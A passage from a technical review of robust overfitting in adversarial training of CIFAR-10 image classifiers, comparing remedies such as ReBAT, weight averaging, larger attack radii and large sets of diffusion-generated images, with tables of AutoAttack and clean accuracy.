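$$\ell(x,y;\theta) = \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\varphi(x)\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two networks' predictions are. ReBAT also decays the learning rate much less, on the theory that a large decay makes the optimiser too strong relative to the attacker. For the PreActResNet-18, the decay factor is 1.5 instead of 10, so the first decay lowers the rate from 0.1 to about 0.067.

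The table compares remedies that Wang and colleagues tested on this network over 200 epochs. Temporal ensembling, the remedy from *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, takes its soft targets from the network's own earlier predictions. The distillation method uses two teachers, one robust and one trained on clean data.

| Method | AutoAttack accuracy, best checkpoint | AutoAttack accuracy, final checkpoint | Clean accuracy, final checkpoint |
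|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 47.51% | 42.31% | 84.67% |
| Weight averaging | 49.89% | 43.83% | 84.94% |
| Weight averaging and CutMix | 49.67% | 49.59% | 80.30% |
| AWP | 50.09% | 49.85% | 80.62% |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.12% | 49.09% | 82.59% |
| Distillation and weight averaging | 49.82% | 49.37% | 84.48% |
| ReBAT | 51.13% | 51.22% | 81.91% |

ReBAT's robust training accuracy was 65% at epoch 200, compared with over 80% for PGD-AT. That is close to the 60% that Wu, Xia and Wang's baseline had reached when it peaked. ReBAT's best checkpoint also came later, at about epoch 170 instead of 110. We would expect these results if late fitting does the harm.

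Most remedies that prevent the decline also end with lower clean accuracy than PGD-AT. This makes sense if late-fitted images help with clean accuracy, as the experiments on low-quality images suggested. Distillation is the exception, perhaps because one of its teachers was trained on clean images.

ReBAT changes both the loss and the learning rate, and a series of runs separates their effects. All of these use weight averaging.

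| Decay factor | λ | AutoAttack accuracy, best | AutoAttack accuracy, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 49.89% | 43.83% |
| 10 | 10, then 60 | 50.56% | 48.98% |
| 4 | 0 | 50.38% | 46.95% |
| 4 | 4 | 51.00% | 49.02% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 50.81% | 50.58% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 51.13% | 51.22% |

The small decay alone prevents most of the decline in accuracy. With a factor of 1.5 and no extra loss term, accuracy falls by only 0.23 points. The soft targets matter more when the decay is large. With a factor of 10, they cut the decline from 6.1 points to 1.6.

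Without robust overfitting, training can also continue for longer. When Wang and colleagues added CutMix to ReBAT, final AutoAttack accuracy rose from 50.22% at 200 epochs to 51.32% at 500. Weight averaging with CutMix gained almost nothing from the same extension (49.59% to 49.70%). But ReBAT without CutMix reached 51.22% in 200 epochs. At the reported speeds, that run takes about 7.6 hours on an RTX 3090, while the 500-epoch ReBAT run with CutMix takes about 24, roughly three times as long for 0.1 points more accuracy.

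### A larger radius after the decay

Another way to make the training images harder to fit is to strengthen the attack. Wang and colleagues trained at a radius of 8/255 until the learning rate dropped, then switched to a larger radius and more PGD steps. They still tested at 8/255. They used weight averaging and decayed the learning rate by the usual factor of 10.

| Radius after the decay | AutoAttack accuracy, best | AutoAttack accuracy, final | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint |
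|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 49.89% | 43.83% | 83.50% |
| 10/255 | 50.89% | 46.13% | 80.66% |
| 12/255 | 50.99% | 47.66% | 78.17% |
| 14/255 | 50.28% | 48.53% | 73.92% |
| 16/255 | 49.58% | 48.53% | 69.51% |

The decline shrinks steadily as the radius grows, from 6.1 points to 1.1. Peak robustness improves only up to a radius of 12/255, and clean accuracy falls throughout. At 16/255, the network has lost 14 points of clean accuracy and its best checkpoint is slightly less robust than the baseline's. A moderate increase can still be useful. ReBAT with a radius of 10/255 after the decay ended training with 51.39% AutoAttack accuracy, 0.17 points higher than ordinary ReBAT, but its clean accuracy was about three points lower.

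### How more images delay fitting

More training data slows fitting without making any single image harder to fit. In Li and Li's model, the time needed to memorise the noise grows with the number of training images, while the time needed to learn the shared signal doesn't. Extra images should therefore give the network longer to learn useful features before it memorises the noise.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also points to data rather than network size as the current bottleneck. It describes networks whose output can't change faster than their input, which makes it possible to prove that a prediction is robust. After 3,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, these networks fitted the training set robustly but did much worse on test images.

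In 2020, Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the training data, using labels from a classifier trained on clean images. This lowered the best robust test error to 40.2%, from 46.7% with early stopping alone. No other remedy they tested clearly improved on early stopping. The error averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs, but it varied so much between epochs (a standard deviation of 4.3 points) that they attribute most of the gap between this average and the best error to noise, not overfitting.

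Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, made much larger datasets practical. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) varied the number of generated CIFAR-10 images from zero to 50 million. They trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES, weight averaging and label smoothing for 400 epochs. An epoch here means 50,000 images, however large the dataset is.

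In the table, "average passes" is the number of images processed by the best epoch, divided by the number of different images available.

| Generated images | Best epoch | Average passes by then | AutoAttack accuracy, best | AutoAttack accuracy, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 86 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 91 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 73 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
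| 500,000 | 395 | 36 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 394 | 19 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 395 | 0.4 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

This is some of the best evidence that late fitting causes robust overfitting. The decline shrinks from 9.1 points to almost nothing as the dataset grows, and the best epoch moves later. In the four runs with a clear decline, the peak came after each example had been used a similar number of times on average, between 73 and 91. The other three runs ended long before that point. Robust training accuracy was also lower with more generated data, while without any, the training loss approached zero.

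The learning rate is a possible confound, because it was lower by the time the later peaks arrived. But when Wang, Pang and colleagues lengthened a run without generated data from 400 to 800 epochs, the best epoch moved only from 86 to 88. The learning rate in these two runs may have been low enough for memorisation from early on. Both used a rate of 0.2 with batches of 2,048, which corresponds to about 0.0125 with batches of 128 under the common rule of thumb that the learning rate scales with the batch size. That is close to the 0.01 at which Rice and colleagues' smaller network overfitted after its first decay.

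Once there is enough data, other ways of slowing memorisation add little. With a million generated images, CutMix lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 63.35% to 62.81%, and none of the other four augmentations improved it. Label smoothing with s = 0.1 still improved it by half a point.

### Epochs, updates and repeats

With 20 million generated images, longer training kept improving robustness. Final AutoAttack accuracy rose from 63.84% with 400 epochs of training to 67.30% with 2,400, and there was almost no difference between the best and final checkpoints. Without generated data, increasing training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%.

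A run of 2,400 epochs sounds twelve times as long as the standard 200, but that depends on what one counts. Each of its epochs contains 10,000 original images and 40,000 generated ones, in batches of 2,048:

| | Standard run | Run with 20 million generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs of 50,000 images | 200 | 2,400 |
| Batch size | 128 | 2,048 |
| Weight updates | About 78,000 | About 59,000 |
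| Images processed | 10 million | 120 million |
| Times each original image appears | 200 | 480 |
| Times each generated image appears | – | About 5 |

The longer run processes twelve times as many images but makes fewer weight updates. If an epoch is defined as one pass through all the available images, the run lasts only about six epochs. Compute depends mostly on the total number of images processed, whereas memorisation depends mostly on how many times each image is used.

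Each original image appears 480 times, far more often than in a standard run, yet robust test accuracy doesn't fall. Perhaps the generated images, which make up the other 80% of every batch, keep the network from fitting details of individual photographs. Measuring robust training error separately on the original and generated images would show whether the network memorises the originals without harm or never memorises them.

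### Hundreds of millions of images

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, went further. To find out how robustness depends on scale, they trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. With rare exceptions, each image appeared only once. In epochs of 50,000 images, these runs lasted from 100 to 2,000 epochs. For a given quality of data, the loss followed

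$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. The other letters are constants fitted to the runs.

Their strongest network, a WRN-94-16, trained on 500 million samples, or 10,000 epochs. One in eight samples was an original CIFAR-10 image, so each original appeared about 1,250 times. The network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. Wang, Pang and colleagues' best network, a WRN-70-16 trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images, reached 70.69% under AutoAttack.

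The formula gives a limit near 90% robust accuracy, partly because some perturbed images no longer clearly show their labelled class. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 perturbed test images that fooled their best network to three members of their own team and to GPT-4. These judges found 727 of the images, about 7% of the whole test set, invalid in this way. An attack at 8/255 can therefore make a label wrong, which bears on the label-noise account of overfitting. The study was small and mainly concerned test images, though preliminary results suggest that training attacks can also make labels wrong.

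In these runs, overfitting began sooner on lower-quality generated images, which doesn't fit the late-fitting idea. The network saw almost none of these images twice, so the overfitting can't have come from memorising repeated images. The network was probably learning quirks of the generated images that real photographs don't share, and more images of the same quality won't solve that problem.

There is less to report on training length from 2025 and 2026. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard data in *VanillaBench* (2026) covers 98 robust models at radius 8/255, all published between 2018 and 2024. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still relies on the 2024 scaling results for CIFAR-10. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) looks for gains beyond those from extra images by training classifiers to match a diffusion model's internal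 representations, and reports consistent improvements across several datasets.

### Results that late fitting doesn't explain

Several remedies reduce the late decline in robust accuracy without raising its peak. With cutout, Rice and colleagues' PreActResNet-18 had a best robust test error of 46.7%, the same as without it, and a final error of 48.8%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, gave 46.3% and 49.1%. These results are compatible with late fitting being harmful, since blocking memorisation only preserves what the network has already learned. A higher peak therefore needs another explanation.

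PGD-AT hardly overfits on MobileNetV2, a small network. Its AutoAttack accuracy falls only from 46.01% at the best checkpoint to 45.27%. ReBAT still raised the best-checkpoint accuracy to 47.66%. Some of its benefit must therefore come from something other than preventing the decline, and weight averaging is the obvious candidate.

Robust training accuracy also doesn't determine by itself how much robust test accuracy a network loses. Lee and Chung's student networks, which learned from an uncertain teacher, fitted about as much of the training set as Wu, Xia and Wang's baseline, but they lost only half a point of robust test accuracy, while the baseline lost more than eight. The setups differ, but the comparison suggests that robust overfitting depends on which labels a network fits as well as how many images it fits.

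On SVHN with an ℓ2 attack, AWP raised the best robust accuracy from 66.87% to 72.57%, but the drop from that best to the end of training grew from 1.8 points to 4.8. The final network was still more robust than the one trained without AWP, so AWP helped, but not by preventing overfitting.

A model can keep getting worse on new data even after it has fitted every training example. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) studies linear classifiers on data with no wrong labels. Weakening the penalty on large weights well past the point of 100% robust training accuracy made the classifiers substantially worse on new data. A stronger penalty or early stopping avoided this. No unfitted examples remained, so the decline came from increasing the robust margin further, which training error doesn't measure.

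The training objective may also be partly responsible. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) replaces the usual attack on the cross-entropy loss with one that maximises the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one, and reports that robust overfitting disappears. Late fitting can't be harmful in itself if networks trained this way still fit nearly all their perturbed training images. If they fit fewer, the method would be another way of preventing late fitting.
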